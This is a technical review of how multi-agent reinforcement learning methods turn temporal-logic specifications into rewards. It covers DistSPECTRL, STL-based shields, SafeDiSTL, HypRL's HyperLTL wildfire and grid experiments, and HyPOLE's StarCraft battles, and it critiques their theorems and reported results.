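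Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, note that earlier robustness rewards don't guarantee that an optimal policy satisfies the formula. For a single agent, they keep a sparse reward for success and add a shaping potential based on the estimated distance remaining through the automaton. They say that this preserves the optimal policies, but their potential isn't zero when an episode runs out of time. The shaping can therefore favour a policy that fails close to the goal over one that succeeds slightly more often.

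### Softer minimums

Another remedy is to replace the minimum with a smooth approximation that every part influences. A common choice, which *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) uses for "and", is

−(1/k) log(e^(−k·a₁) + … + e^(−k·aₘ)),

where a₁, …, aₘ are the scores of the parts and k sets the sharpness. For robots A and B, with scores of −3 and −1 and k = 1, this gives −3.13. When B improves to −0.5, the total rises to −3.08. B now gets a signal, but its improvement of 0.5 raises the team's score by only 0.05.

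The approximation can be too low by up to log(m)/k. With k = 1, two robots that have both arrived with a margin of 0.5 get a team score of −0.19, as if they had failed. Raising k to 5 reduces the maximum error from 0.69 to 0.14, but it also reduces B's share of the signal at the original positions from 12% to less than 0.01%, so B's progress again has almost no effect on the team score.

Smoothing the maximum in the same way makes the score too high, which is more dangerous. Suppose a robot parks 1.1 metres from its target for 100 steps, so that "distance below 1" scores −0.1 at each step. With k = 10, the smoothed score for "eventually" is −0.1 + log(100)/10 ≈ 0.36, which is positive even though the robot never arrives. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-∂STL*, found this error in simulations of a wheeled robot and a robot arm working beside a person. When they used the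 smoothed score as a constraint, their optimizer returned a path for the wheeled robot that violated the specification.

A score is sound if it is never positive for a run that violates the formula. Damera and colleagues show another weakness in a standard sound approximation: as the arm's task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the signal on the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04, because the rest went to the many harmless moments. Their own approximation is also sound, and it kept the share at 1 by giving no weight to parts far enough from the worst. In the example with two robots, it would give B no weight unless the smoothing parameter were above 2. Concentrating on the worst moment helps prevent collisions, but a team's reward also needs to cover robots that aren't in the worst position.

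Averages give every part more influence. The average for A and B rises from −2 to −1.75 when B improves. But if A is exactly at its target and scores 1, while B is 1.5 metres from its own and scores −0.5, the average is a positive 0.25 even though the team has failed. More careful averages avoid this by checking the signs of the parts first. Varnai and Dimarogonas warn that such a measure can reward partial progress so strongly that learning gets stuck in complex tasks. They also prove that no rule with shadow-lifting is associative, so (a ∧ b) ∧ c and a ∧ (b ∧ c) can score differently.

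### Giving every agent a copy of the task

*DistSPECTRL* (Eappen and Jagannathan, 2022) distributes a specification among agents that move in continuous space. It starts from SPECTRL, a language that Jothimurugan and colleagues designed for single agents. A designer writes "achieve b" for a goal, "φ ensuring b" for a condition that must hold throughout, "φ₁; φ₂" for tasks in sequence and "φ₁ or φ₂" for a choice. A program compiles the specification into a task monitor, an automaton that can also store numbers, such as the best score so far.

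Eappen and Jagannathan distinguish local goals, which each agent reaches in its own time, from global goals, which all agents must reach at once. A single monitor for ten agents with three local sub-tasks each would need on the order of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states. Giving each agent its own copy reduces this to about 30. Agents wait for one another before a global goal. If a choice between branches affects a later global goal, the agents decide by majority vote. Even after training, checking a global goal requires every agent's position.

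At the end of an episode, each agent receives a reward based on how many stages it completed and how close it came to the next. Suppose that closeness is always between −10 and 10 and the task has three stages. Leaving out a constant, an unfinished run scores

closeness + 20 × (completed stages − 3).

A run that completes one stage scores between −50 and −30, and one that completes two scores between −30 and −10. A run therefore never scores lower than one that completes fewer stages. The agents can learn from failed runs, although they still have to work out which of their actions helped.

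As with ARMS, a reward that ranks runs correctly can still rank policies wrongly. If success scores 0 and closeness is 0 in every failed run, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time and completes no stages when it fails averages −6. A policy that succeeds only 85% of the time but completes two stages when it fails has a higher average, −3.

The table gives the percentage of the specification that agents satisfied after training. The centralized version uses one SPECTRL monitor for the whole team. The agents in the last column trained on DistSPECTRL's reward but couldn't observe the monitor's state.

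| Task | DistSPECTRL | Centralized | Monitor hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents meet at two places in turn | 99.6 | 100.0 | 91.2 |
| Three agents meet at three places in turn | 99.1 | 97.4 | 0.0 |
| Three agents make a local choice, reach a local goal, then meet twice | 97.3 | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| Eight StarCraft soldiers repeatedly retreat together and attack | 86.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The last column shows that a good reward may be useless to agents that don't know which stage they are in. The centralized version did about as well on simple meetings but failed completely in StarCraft.

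Global goals also hide progress, because their score is 1 minus the largest distance of any agent from its place. Eappen and Jagannathan also train in stages, first with groups of two agents, then four, then the whole team. In a smaller group, the worst-placed agent hides the progress of fewer others, which may be part of why this helps. Six agents with one local goal and two meetings satisfied 94% of the specification with staged training and 0% without it. Ten agents with two meetings satisfied 97% with it and 72% without it, but the centralized version reached 99%. The method requires that whenever the whole team satisfies the specification, every smaller group does too. A task such as "collect 100 fruits", where each robot can carry only ten, breaks this condition.

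### Adding deadlines and safety requirements

Signal Temporal Logic (STL) uses the same kind of score but adds time limits to its operators. For example, ◇[0,20] means "at some point in the next 20 seconds". Larsson Forsberg, Nikou and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent transformer-accelerated RL for satisfaction of STL specifications*, give every agent its own formula and reward it at each step with the robustness of the run so far. A teammate's failure therefore no longer hides an agent's progress. However, the designer has to divide the task among the agents, and the sum of these scores may rank runs differently from the final score. A central neural network chooses every agent's actions, so the agents must keep sending it their observations after training.

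*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Guided by Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) also uses a formula for each agent, covering its task and safety requirements. It scores only a recent stretch of the run, because a score for the whole run is hard to trace to particular actions. The reward uses a weighted sum of the requirements' scores instead of the minimum. Every requirement therefore affects the reward, but a large margin on one can compensate for violating another. With equal weights, a car that keeps 8 metres more than the required distance from other cars but stops 6 metres short of its destination gets a total of 2, while the minimum would be −6.

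Wang and colleagues therefore use a safety shield instead of relying on the reward for safety. The shield checks each chosen action against a condition that limits how fast a car may use up its safety margin. If the action violates the condition, the shield substitutes the closest control input that meets it. They tested this in the driving simulator CARLA, in a scenario where broken-down vehicles block three lanes and the learning cars must pass through the one that remains. The table shows the share of episodes without a collision.

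| Method | Three cars | Six cars |
|---|---|---|
| STL reward with shield | 97% | 90% |
| Hand-written reward, multi-agent PPO | 74% | 64% |
| Hand-written reward, multi-agent A2C | 88% | 68% |
| Hand-written reward, multi-agent PPO without shield | 65% | 20% |

The labels suggest that the middle two methods also used the shield. If so, the shield made a larger difference than the STL reward with six cars, raising multi-agent PPO from 20% to 64%, but a smaller one with three. The remaining collisions show the limits of the shield's mathematical guarantee, which assumes a simplified model of how cars move.

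The evidence that the STL reward improves task performance is weaker. Wang and colleagues compared all methods by total STL reward, which only their own agents were trained to maximize. In two simpler tasks, where agents had to cover one set of landmarks and then another, those agents scored only 7 or 8 points higher, with standard deviations of 18 to 34.

*SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) returns to a single formula for the team, but uses it only as a constraint alongside an ordinary task reward. In one of its tasks, three robots must push a shared package to a goal without ever letting it touch an obstacle. If the package does touch one, penalizing all the robots equally can discourage those that were pushing in a useful direction.

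The program first penalizes each step by how much it worsens the deepest violation so far, so the penalties add up to the violation of the whole run. It then calculates how strongly each robot's action at that step affected the team's robustness by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion. If the violation deepens by 0.2 and the three robots' influences are in the ratio 6:3:1, their penalties are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which average 0.2. The calculation uses the size of each influence but ignores its direction, so a robot that was pushing the package away from the obstacle can be penalized as much as one that was pushing toward it.

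Zheng and colleagues compared this method with multi-agent PPO without the constraint and with a version that assigns every robot the same cost. A run counts as a safe success if the package reaches the goal without touching an obstacle.

| Obstacles | SafeDiSTL | Equal costs | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3.5% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

The improvement with one obstacle is large, although the unconstrained robots reached the goal in 76% of runs, compared with 42%. With three obstacles, all the methods nearly always failed, and the difference between SafeDiSTL and equal costs is smaller than the variation between training runs. SafeDiSTL did better in a traffic simulation where six districts send cars through a shared centre. It completed 71% as many trips as the unconstrained method while almost eliminating overload in the centre,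 and the two constrained competitors completed only 48% and 43%. The method needs a differentiable simulator, or many extra simulations to estimate the same influences. Zheng and colleagues warn that these gradients may be hard to obtain when robots make frequent physical contact.

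## HypRL: specifications that relate one agent's behaviour to another's

Some team requirements relate one agent's run to another's. For example, a medic may enter a burning building only after a firefighter has been there. HypRL, which Hsu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, lets a designer write such requirements in HyperLTL, an extension of LTL that relates several traces. It then computes one robustness score from all the agents' runs and uses it as the reward.

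### What the hand-set rewards do to the medic

The wildfire example uses a three-by-three grid, with cells a, b, c in the bottom row, d, e, f in the middle row and g, h, i in the top row. The firefighter and the medic both start in a. The right-hand column (c, f and i) is burning, and there are victims in f and g. The hand-set rewards are +50 per fire, +10 per victim and −100 for breaking a safety rule.

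The firefighter's quickest route is a, b, c, f, i. To stay in range, the medic paces between a and d before going to g. If the firefighter instead went through the centre (a, b, e, f, i, f, c), the medic could walk straight to g and then on to f. If both agents move at the same time, the two plans compare as follows.

| | Firefighter takes its quickest route | Firefighter goes through the centre |
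|---|---|---|
| Fires go out at steps | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 6 |
| Medic reaches victims at steps | 4, 7 | 2, 5 |

With Hsu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.995, and with each reward given once, the first plan is worth about 0.8 more because a fire counts five times as much as a victim. Swapping the two weights makes the second plan worth about 0.8 more. So a designer could get the medic to the victims sooner by changing the weights, but the right weights depend on the map.

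Both plans satisfy all the requirements, since "eventually" sets no deadline. Replacing the weights with a formula therefore doesn't determine which plan is better. Any preference for a quick rescue has to come from how the program turns the formula into a reward.

### "For all, there exists"

*Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) introduced HyperLTL, mainly for security policies. Such policies often can't be checked on one trace at a time. Winter and Zimmermann (2024), in *Tracy, Traces, and Transducers*, imagine an office worker who sends a document to the printer twice and gets it only the second time. Neither run alone proves that the printer is unpredictable, but the pair does, because it has the same input and different outputs. A HyperLTL formula starts with quantifiers that pick traces, and labels each fact with the trace it belongs to:

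∀τ₁ ∀τ₂. □(in_τ₁ ↔ in_τ₂) → □(out_τ₁ ↔ out_τ₂).

This reads "for all traces τ₁ and τ₂, if their inputs always agree, then their outputs always agree".

The kinds of quantifier and their order both matter. Suppose two agents each leave a room by the left or the right door, and ψ means that they use the same door.

- ∀τ₁ ∀τ₂. ψ is false, because one may go left and the other right.
- ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂. ψ is true. Whichever door the first agent uses, there is a run in which the second uses it too.
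- ∃τ₂ ∀τ₁. ψ is false, because no single run of the second agent matches both runs of the first.

For the wildfire, Hsu and colleagues write ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂. ψ, where τ₁ is the firefighter's trace and τ₂ is the medic's. The formula ψ includes the earlier formulas for the fires, the radio limit and the burning cells, and adds ◇f₂ ∧ ◇g₂ for the victims. They argue that existing methods implicitly use "for all, for all", which is too restrictive, and that "for all, there exists" lets the medic's path depend on the firefighter's.

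If τ₁ ranges over everything the firefighter could do, this formula is false, because the firefighter could stand still and then nothing the medic does would put out the fires. Hsu and colleagues instead evaluate the formula on the runs that the learned policies produce, one per agent. But under their definitions, "for all τ₁" then covers the medic's run as well, so the medic would also have to visit all three fires. Their algorithm avoids this by always using the firefighter's run for τ₁ and the medic's for τ₂.

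### From the formula to a policy

HypRL first replaces each "there exists" with a Skolem function, which takes the traces covered by any preceding "for all" and returns the trace that must exist. In the door example, the function maps left to left and right to right. In a formula that starts ∀τ₁ ∃τ₂ ∀τ₃ ∃τ₄, the function for τ₂ depends on τ₁, and the one for τ₄ depends on τ₁ and τ₃. A set of traces satisfies a formula exactly when suitable Skolem functions exist. In the wildfire example, the function takes the firefighter's run and returns a run for the medic.

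A Skolem function may use the whole first trace, while a policy can use only the part up to the current step. Suppose the first agent tosses a coin at step 5 to choose its door, and the second agent has to choose at step 1. The "for all, there exists" formula is still true, but no policy for the second agent can match the first more than half the time. Winter and Zimmermann show that, on infinite traces, some true formulas have no computable Skolem function, for much the same reason. HypRL's agents are teammates, so the first could learn to choose the left door every time, but the problem remains when chance affects the first agent's run.

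The second step is to score the runs. The program zips the traces, pairing up their entries step by step, and applies the usual robustness rules to the result. To score φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"), the program finds a value for each step, which is the lower of ψ's score there and φ's lowest score at any earlier step. The score of φ U ψ is the highest of these values.

Hsu and colleagues score "the agent is in this cell" as 1 minus its distance in moves, and the radio limit as 3 minus the distance between the agents. At the start, the firefighter is four moves from i, which gives −3. The medic is three moves from f, which gives −2, and the radio limit scores 3. The team's score is the lowest of these, −3. If the firefighter takes its quickest route and the medic paces, the score from step 0 to step 7 is

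−3, −2, −1, −1, −1, −1, 0, 1.

The plan through the centre scores −3, −2, −1, −1 and then 0 from step 4 on. It never gets above 0, although it satisfies every requirement. The reason is that "the medic is not in cell i" scores the medic's distance from i minus 1, which is 0 when the medic is in the next cell. The score thus includes a safety margin that nobody asked for. From step 9, the plan in which the medic paces has the higher total. (A third plan does better than both from step 7. The firefighter puts out i, f and c in that order, and the medic waits at g until it can approach f without standing next to a fire. It reaches the victims at steps 2 and 6.)

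Hsu and colleagues wrote these robustness functions by hand, but they plan to build a tool to generate them. Their function for avoiding collisions contains a similar slip. The formula requires the agents to be in different cells, but the function returns the distance between them minus 1. Agents in neighbouring cells therefore score 0, as if they were on the verge of a violation, and the inequality given for this requirement is false for them.

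In the last step, a standard algorithm trains the agents, using the score as their reward. The program recalculates the score after every move from the runs so far. The experiments use PPO, DQN (Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table) and CQ-learning, in which each agent starts by tracking only its own position.

### Two theorems with gaps

Hsu and colleagues' first theorem states that policies that are optimal for the formula with Skolem functions also maximize the probability of satisfying the original formula. The proof assumes that the optimal policies maximize, at every step, the probability that robustness converges to its maximum value, and it equates this with maximizing the probability of satisfaction. But a run satisfies a formula whenever its robustness is positive, even if it is far below the maximum. Suppose one policy always achieves a robustness of 1, while another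 achieves the maximum of 3 half the time and fails otherwise. The second is more likely to reach the maximum but less likely to satisfy the formula.

There may also be no policy that is best at every step. In the wildfire example, the plan through the centre scores higher at step 4 (0 against −1), but the plan with the pacing medic scores higher at step 7 (1 against 0).

The second theorem states that the optimal neural network provides the Skolem functions and policies that optimize satisfaction. Its proof starts from the standard result that every discounted Markov decision process has an optimal policy. That result requires the reward to depend only on the current state and action, but robustness depends on the whole run so far. The program could fix this by adding the missing history to the state. However, Hsu and colleagues describe the state in the wildfire experiment as the agents'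 coordinates, which don't show which fires are already out.

The proof then uses a minimax theorem as the step from the learned policies to the highest probability of satisfaction. Minimax theorems are about a quantity that one side tries to raise and another tries to lower, but the minimums and maximums in robustness combine the parts of a formula and the steps of a run, with no opponent choosing among them. The algorithm actually maximizes the discounted sum of the scores at each step. As with DistSPECTRL, this can favour a policy that fails more often but by smaller margins.

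### What the quantifiers change

HypRL's reward is the score of ψ, the part of the formula after the quantifiers. Winter and Zimmermann describe how to turn ψ into ordinary LTL by treating "c in trace 1" and "c in trace 2" as separate facts. A designer could therefore compute the same reward from an LTL formula about the team's joint trace, using the rules that Li and colleagues wrote for a single robot. For any given pair of runs, the reward is the same whether the quantifiers are "for all, for all" or "for all, there exists".

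The quantifiers could still determine what each policy can take into account, though in HypRL they restrict little. Under "for all, there exists", the medic's policy receives the firefighter's run as an input, so the medic can adapt to it. If the order were reversed, the medic would have to commit without that information. This could matter a great deal for agents that see only their own surroundings, but in HypRL the firefighter's network also receives the joint state, which contains both agents' positions.

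Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this dependence on shared information as a limitation. HypRL doesn't support fully decentralized policies, in which each agent learns without global observations and rewards, and it assumes that the state is fully observable. *HyPOLE* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of the state.

"For all" is also weaker in HypRL than in logic. If HypRL trained the agents at the two doors with "for all, for all", both could learn to go left, and they would earn the highest possible reward even though the formula is false. Likewise, in the wildfire example, training adjusts the firefighter's policy to raise the score, so the medic learns to work with that particular firefighter and gets no systematic practice with others. To enforce "for all" in its logical sense, a method would have to train the medic with many different firefighters. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei,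 Lucas and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by quantifying over agents' strategies instead of their traces.

A direct test would train agents on the same robustness reward with and without the medic's access to the firefighter's run. Hsu and colleagues don't report such a test. They compare HypRL with hand-written rewards and with one other method, CQ-learning. For the CQ-learning comparison, they had to change the quantifiers to "for all, for all" because CQ-learning starts with agents that ignore each other.

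### When waiting at a wall pays better than reaching the goal

Since the agents are rewarded for their score at every step, a run that scores well early can earn more reward than one that ends with a better score. Suppose a single agent has to reach a goal four cells to its right. It starts at the mouth of a corridor that leads toward the goal but ends at a wall, one cell short. The way round is two moves up, four right and two down. Under "eventually", the score at each step is 1 minus the shortest distance to the goal so far, including the starting distance of 4.

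| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, waiting at the wall | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Score | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Distance, taking the detour | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Score | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −12 |

After ten steps, the agent that never reaches the goal is nine points ahead. The detour then gains a point per step, so it draws level at step 19. In an episode shorter than that, waiting at the wall earns a higher return than satisfying the formula. Discounting can have the same effect in an episode of any length. With γ = 0.9, waiting forever has a discounted return of −2.9, compared with −7.4 for the detour.

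Hsu and colleagues used discount factors of at least 0.95, and their episodes for DQN on the grid maps lasted 300 steps, so a detour this short would have increased the agent's total. But a longer episode doesn't remove the distortion entirely. An agent could walk to the wall first, then turn back and take the detour. It would reach the goal at step 14 instead of step 8, but its total would stay six points above that of an agent that took the detour from the start, however long the episode lasted. The score never falls when the agent moves away again, so getting close early raises the total, even in a dead end.

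The agent also has to find its way round the wall. Once it has got to the wall, its score stays at 0 wherever it goes until it reaches the goal, which is at least 11 moves away. Until then, the reward gives no more guidance than a sparse reward would.

One remedy would be to reward the agent at each step with the change in the score instead of the score itself, as Ritz and colleagues did in their factory. Without discounting, waiting at the wall would then earn 3 and either route to the goal would earn 4, so reaching the goal would rank above waiting in any episode long enough for the agent to get there. The flat stretch after a visit to the wall would remain.

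### Fewer steps, more collisions

In the first experiment, two agents have to reach their own goals on a grid map without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with the shielding method from *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), by ElSayed-Aly, Feng and four colleagues. Like Wang and colleagues' shield, this one replaces unsafe actions, but it is an automaton built in advance from the safety formula and a simplified model of the environment. The computation needed to build it grows exponentially with the number of agents, and on these maps the researchers couldn't build a central shield for more than two agents.

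In both papers, agents were trained with CQ-learning for 1,000 episodes, and the results were averaged over ten runs. The table shows how many steps the agents took to finish and, for HypRL, the average number of collisions; agents with the shield never collided.

| Map | Fewest possible steps | HypRL: steps | HypRL: collisions | Shield: steps in Hsu and colleagues' runs | Shield: steps in the original paper |
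|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 7.6 | 0.25 | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.9 | 0.53 | 75.2 | 12.1 |
| MIT | 18 | 23.2 | 0 | 33.5 | 28.4 |
| SUNY | 10 | 12.5 | 0 | 11.5 | 12.0 |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that HypRL reached the goals in fewer steps on every map but SUNY, and that the shield kept agents safe but added a significant number of steps. Their runs support this, but the results in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* mostly don't. In that paper, the shielded agents were slightly faster than HypRL's on two maps, slightly slower on Pentagon and clearly slower only on MIT. Hsu and colleagues took their implementation and settings from it, so it is unclear why their shielded agents did so much worse on Pentagon than the original ones.

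HypRL didn't reduce collisions on ISR and Pentagon either. In the same runs, agents trained with plain CQ-learning had 0.19 and 0.28 collisions on these maps, compared with 0.25 and 0.53 for HypRL, though the differences are within the margin of error.

One possible reason is that collisions often don't affect the minimum. A collision scores −1, but if an agent hasn't yet come closer than four cells to its goal, the team's score is already −3 or lower, so the collision doesn't reduce it. A collision lowers the score only when both agents have come within one cell of their goals, and by then the run is nearly over. The shield's designers also found that penalties don't reliably prevent collisions. When they raised the penalty for independent Q-learners, some collisions remained, and on two maps the agents stopped trying to reach their goals.

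Hsu and colleagues also trained DQN agents on the four maps. With HypRL, the agents reached their goals more often and learned to avoid collisions in fewer episodes than with a hand-written reward. But the hand-written reward gave feedback only when an agent reached its goal or the two collided, whereas HypRL's score reflects the distance to the goal, so the experiment compares a dense reward with a sparse one. Testing a hand-written reward based on distance would have shown whether the formula adds anything beyond distance information.

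### Treasure, dominoes and a shared resource

Deep Sea Treasure is a benchmark in which a submarine collects treasures on a grid. Hsu and colleagues split the submarine's job between two agents. One must visit the treasures in turn, and the other must keep the number of steps below a limit. The formula also requires both to stay in the same cell, so neither has much freedom to respond to the other.

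In two tests with PPO, agents trained with HypRL collected 0.91 and 1.12 units of treasure per step, while agents trained on the benchmark's usual reward plus a penalty for separating collected 0.17 and 0.12. With DQN, the HypRL agents collected just over 4 units in total in each test, while the comparison agents collected 1.1 and 1.5. A further test measured how many steps the agents needed to collect more than 30 units.

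| Algorithm and training | Usual reward | HypRL |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 500 episodes | 268 | 72 |
| PPO, 1,000 episodes | 40 | 184 |
| DQN, 500 episodes | 926 | 155 |
| DQN, 1,000 episodes | 997 | 340 |

With either algorithm, HypRL's agents needed more than twice as many steps after the longer training as after the shorter training. The PPO agents with the usual reward needed fewer steps and ended up far ahead. Their 30 units in 40 steps is about 0.75 per step, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.12 to 0.17 in the first set of results.

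The Post Correspondence Problem is a puzzle with dominoes that each have one string of letters on the top and another on the bottom. The player lays dominoes in a row, using each as often as needed, so that the top and bottom spell the same word. For example, a domino with "a" over "ab" followed by one with "bc" over "c" spells "abc" on both. Under the formula, every partial match must have an extension that completes it. HypRL's agents found more matches than agents with hand-written rewards, with either five or six dominoes. With six, three of the four hand-written rewards produced no matches.

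The problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can tell for every set of dominoes whether a match exists. HypRL's success is consistent with this, because a program can always find a match that exists by trying every row of one domino, then every row of two, and so on. The robustness function is also less informative here than on the grids. It gives 1 if two strings match and 0 if they don't, so a row that nearly matches scores the same as one whose strings have nothing in common.

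In another experiment, two agents on a 4-by-4 grid share one resource, and each visit to it gives the visitor a unit of energy. The formula requires both agents to keep returning to it and their energy levels to stay within 10 of each other. By the end of training with HypRL, each agent was getting about 40 to 45 units per episode, out of a possible 50. Of the four hand-written rewards, one produced the best possible average but divided the resource unequally, and the other three were also less fair than HypRL. These results are good evidence for rewarding a relation between agents directly, but they don't show any benefit from the "there exists" quantifier, because the formula uses only "for all".

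### Back to the wildfire

Hsu and colleagues trained the firefighter and the medic with PPO for 5,000 episodes. They tried the hand-set rewards both as described and with the values for fires and victims swapped. On the 3-by-3 grid, the agents needed the following average numbers of steps.

| Reward | To put out all fires | To reach all victims |
|---|---|---|
| +50 per fire, +10 per victim | 77 | Not within 1,000 |
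| +10 per fire, +50 per victim | 33 | 787 |
| HypRL | 19 | 144 |

On a 5-by-5 grid, HypRL again did better than the swapped weights. The medic failed to reach the victims within 10,000 steps with the swapped weights, but reached them after about 7,058 steps with the original ones. Hsu and colleagues used the swapped weights for their main comparison because those weights had worked better on the small grid.

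HypRL clearly helped PPO, but the trained agents fell far short of the coordination that motivated the method. HypRL's medic needed 144 steps to reach both victims, whereas the medic in the original example reaches them by step 7 on the same grid, even after wasting time pacing between two cells.

The agents also seem to have broken the radio limit. The formula requires them to stay at most two cells apart at every step, but their reported distance averaged 2.3 on the small grid and 2.1 on the large one. If that distance is measured in moves, as in the robustness function, an average above 2 means they were sometimes out of range.

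## HyPOLE: written tactics as rewards in StarCraft battles

HypRL's medic could adapt to the firefighter because its network received both agents' positions. Outside a simulator, an agent often has only its own observations. Arshia Rafieioskouei and colleagues presented *HyPOLE* at ICML in 2026. It computes rewards from HyperLTL formulas much as Hsu and colleagues did, but its trained agents act without seeing the full state. Most of the experiments are battles from the video game StarCraft II, and the formulas describe combat tactics.

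### Guessing what a teammate is doing

During training, a program can read the firefighter's run from the simulator and pass it to the medic's Skolem function. After training, the medic must act without that information.

Rafieioskouei and colleagues therefore train an encoder-decoder neural network to predict the missing information. One half of the network converts the agent's observation into a code, and the other half converts the code into a prediction. The program stores the agent's 10,000 most recent observations, each with the true state of the environment at that step, and adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error of its predictions. When the agent acts, it feeds the prediction and its observation into a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps and rates the available actions.

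Such predictions are useful when teammates behave predictably. If the others usually gather at a certain passage, a healer can learn to expect them there. But the prediction can contain no information beyond what is in the observation. Suppose a wounded teammate is out of sight and equally likely to be 12 steps west or 12 steps east of the healer. Guessing either place gives an average squared error of 288, while guessing the healer's own position gives 144. The network will therefore learn to predict the healer's own position, even though the teammate is never there.

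The paper's own example of the quantifiers also needs less information than it seems to. A firefighter and a medic each have two possible runs, and they must stay in radio range until the firefighter reaches a certain cell. Three of the four pairs satisfy this, so the paper gives "for all, for all" a satisfaction probability of 0.75. It gives "for all, there exists" a probability of 1, because each of the firefighter's runs has a suitable partner. However, one of the medic's runs suits both. A medic that always took it would satisfy "for all, for all" as well, without knowing the firefighter's route. (HyPOLE does correct a flaw in HypRL's definitions: each quantifier now covers only the runs of its own agent.)

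### When separate choices make the best joint choice

HyPOLE trains its agents with value decomposition. Each agent i has its own estimate Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) of how good action aᵢ is after its history hᵢ. During training, the algorithm relates these estimates to a value Q(h, a) for the whole team's histories and actions, which it learns from the shared reward. Afterwards, each agent picks the action with its own highest estimate. HyPOLE uses three algorithms of this kind:

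- VDN adds the individual estimates together.
- QMIX combines them with a neural network whose weights can't be negative, so raising one agent's estimate never lowers the team's. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also let these weights depend on the full state, which is available in training.
- QTRAN learns an unrestricted team value separately. It then trains the sum of the individual estimates, plus a correction that doesn't depend on the actions, to equal that value for the best joint action and not to fall below it for any other.

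Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, named the condition that makes separate choices safe. The individual estimates satisfy individual-global-max (IGM) if

argmax Q(h, a) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Q_N(h_N, a_N)),

where argmax means the action with the highest value. In other words, the agents' separate favourites together make up the team's best joint action.

Suppose two fighters can each block a gap, fall back to the left or fall back to the right. The team gets 10 if both block, −12 if only one does and 0 if neither does. If VDN fits all nine combinations equally, blocking averages −4.67 and falling back averages −4, so both fighters fall back and the team gets 0. QMIX can't represent these payoffs either, because it must rank each agent's actions in the same order whatever the partner does. *QMIX* (2018) acknowledges this limit for any task where an agent's best action depends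 on what the others do at the same moment. QTRAN can represent the solution. If each fighter values blocking at 5 and falling back at 0, the sums are 10, 5 and 0, which equal the true payoff for the best joint action and are never below it for the others.

HyPOLE proves that if an algorithm learns the optimal team value and satisfies IGM, its policies maximize the probability of satisfying the formula with Skolem functions. For VDN, this requires the true team value to be a sum of individual values, and for QMIX it requires the true team value to rise with each individual value. QTRAN requires only that suitable individual estimates exist, but it still has to find them. Rashid and colleagues note that solving QTRAN's conditions exactly takes too much computation, and that its approximation is hard to optimize and does poorly in StarCraft. HyPOLE's experiments also include independent Q-learning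 (IQL), which the theorem doesn't cover because IQL has no team value.

Hidden information is a further problem for all of these algorithms. If the medic's best move depends on something only the firefighter has seen, no estimate based on the medic's history can be right in every case, and IGM fails. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also warns that a suitable decomposition may not exist. Yet HyPOLE introduced "there exists" for these situations. Its proof assumes that the encoder-decoder reconstructs the other agent's run accurately, which is possible only if the medic's own observations already reveal that run. Like HypRL, the proof also treats the highest total robustness as the highest probability of success.

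### The battles and their usual reward

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark, known as SMAC. A separate agent controls each soldier. It can see up to a distance of 9 and shoot up to a distance of 6, and it can't tell a teammate beyond its sight range from a dead one. The game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The agents win if they kill every enemy within the time limit and lose if time runs out.

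The standard reward gives points for damage dealt, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning, so a team that kills 20 of 24 enemies and then loses gets as many points from kills as it would have got for winning. The reward is then scaled so that the highest possible total is 20, as *Shapley Machine* (2025) describes. SMAC also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls learning from wins and losses "prohibitively hard" in most of the battles. Rafieioskouei and colleagues also got much worse results with the sparse reward in early tests, so they compared HyPOLE with the standard one.

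That reward reflects healing, survival and good positioning only through the damage and kills they lead to. HyPOLE's formulas specify several of these directly.

| Tactic | What the formula asks for |
|---|---|
| Focus fire | All allies keep the same enemy in range and keep doing damage until an enemy dies, and they continue like this until they win |
| Kiting | Agents attack only when their weapons are ready |
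| Healing | The Medivac, a healer, moves toward allies with low health and heals them |
| Choke point | Agents hold the narrow passage and damage enemies from there |
| Defence | Agents keep out of every enemy's range |

Kiting normally means making enemies give chase while staying far enough away to avoid harm. HyPOLE's formula covers only the timing of the shots.

### Results by map

Rafieioskouei and colleagues trained each combination ten times and reported the median share of test battles won. In the table, "ahead" means a higher win rate than the same algorithm achieved with the standard reward.

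| Map | Formula | Result with HyPOLE |
|---|---|---|
| 3m: three marines on each side | Focus fire | All methods similar |
| 8m: eight marines on each side | Focus fire | Ahead with all four algorithms, by up to about 60 points for IQL |
| 2s3z: mixed teams of five | Focus fire | QTRAN and IQL ahead; VDN unstable |
| 3s5z: mixed teams of eight | Focus fire | Ahead by the end; QMIX behind for the first 700,000 steps |
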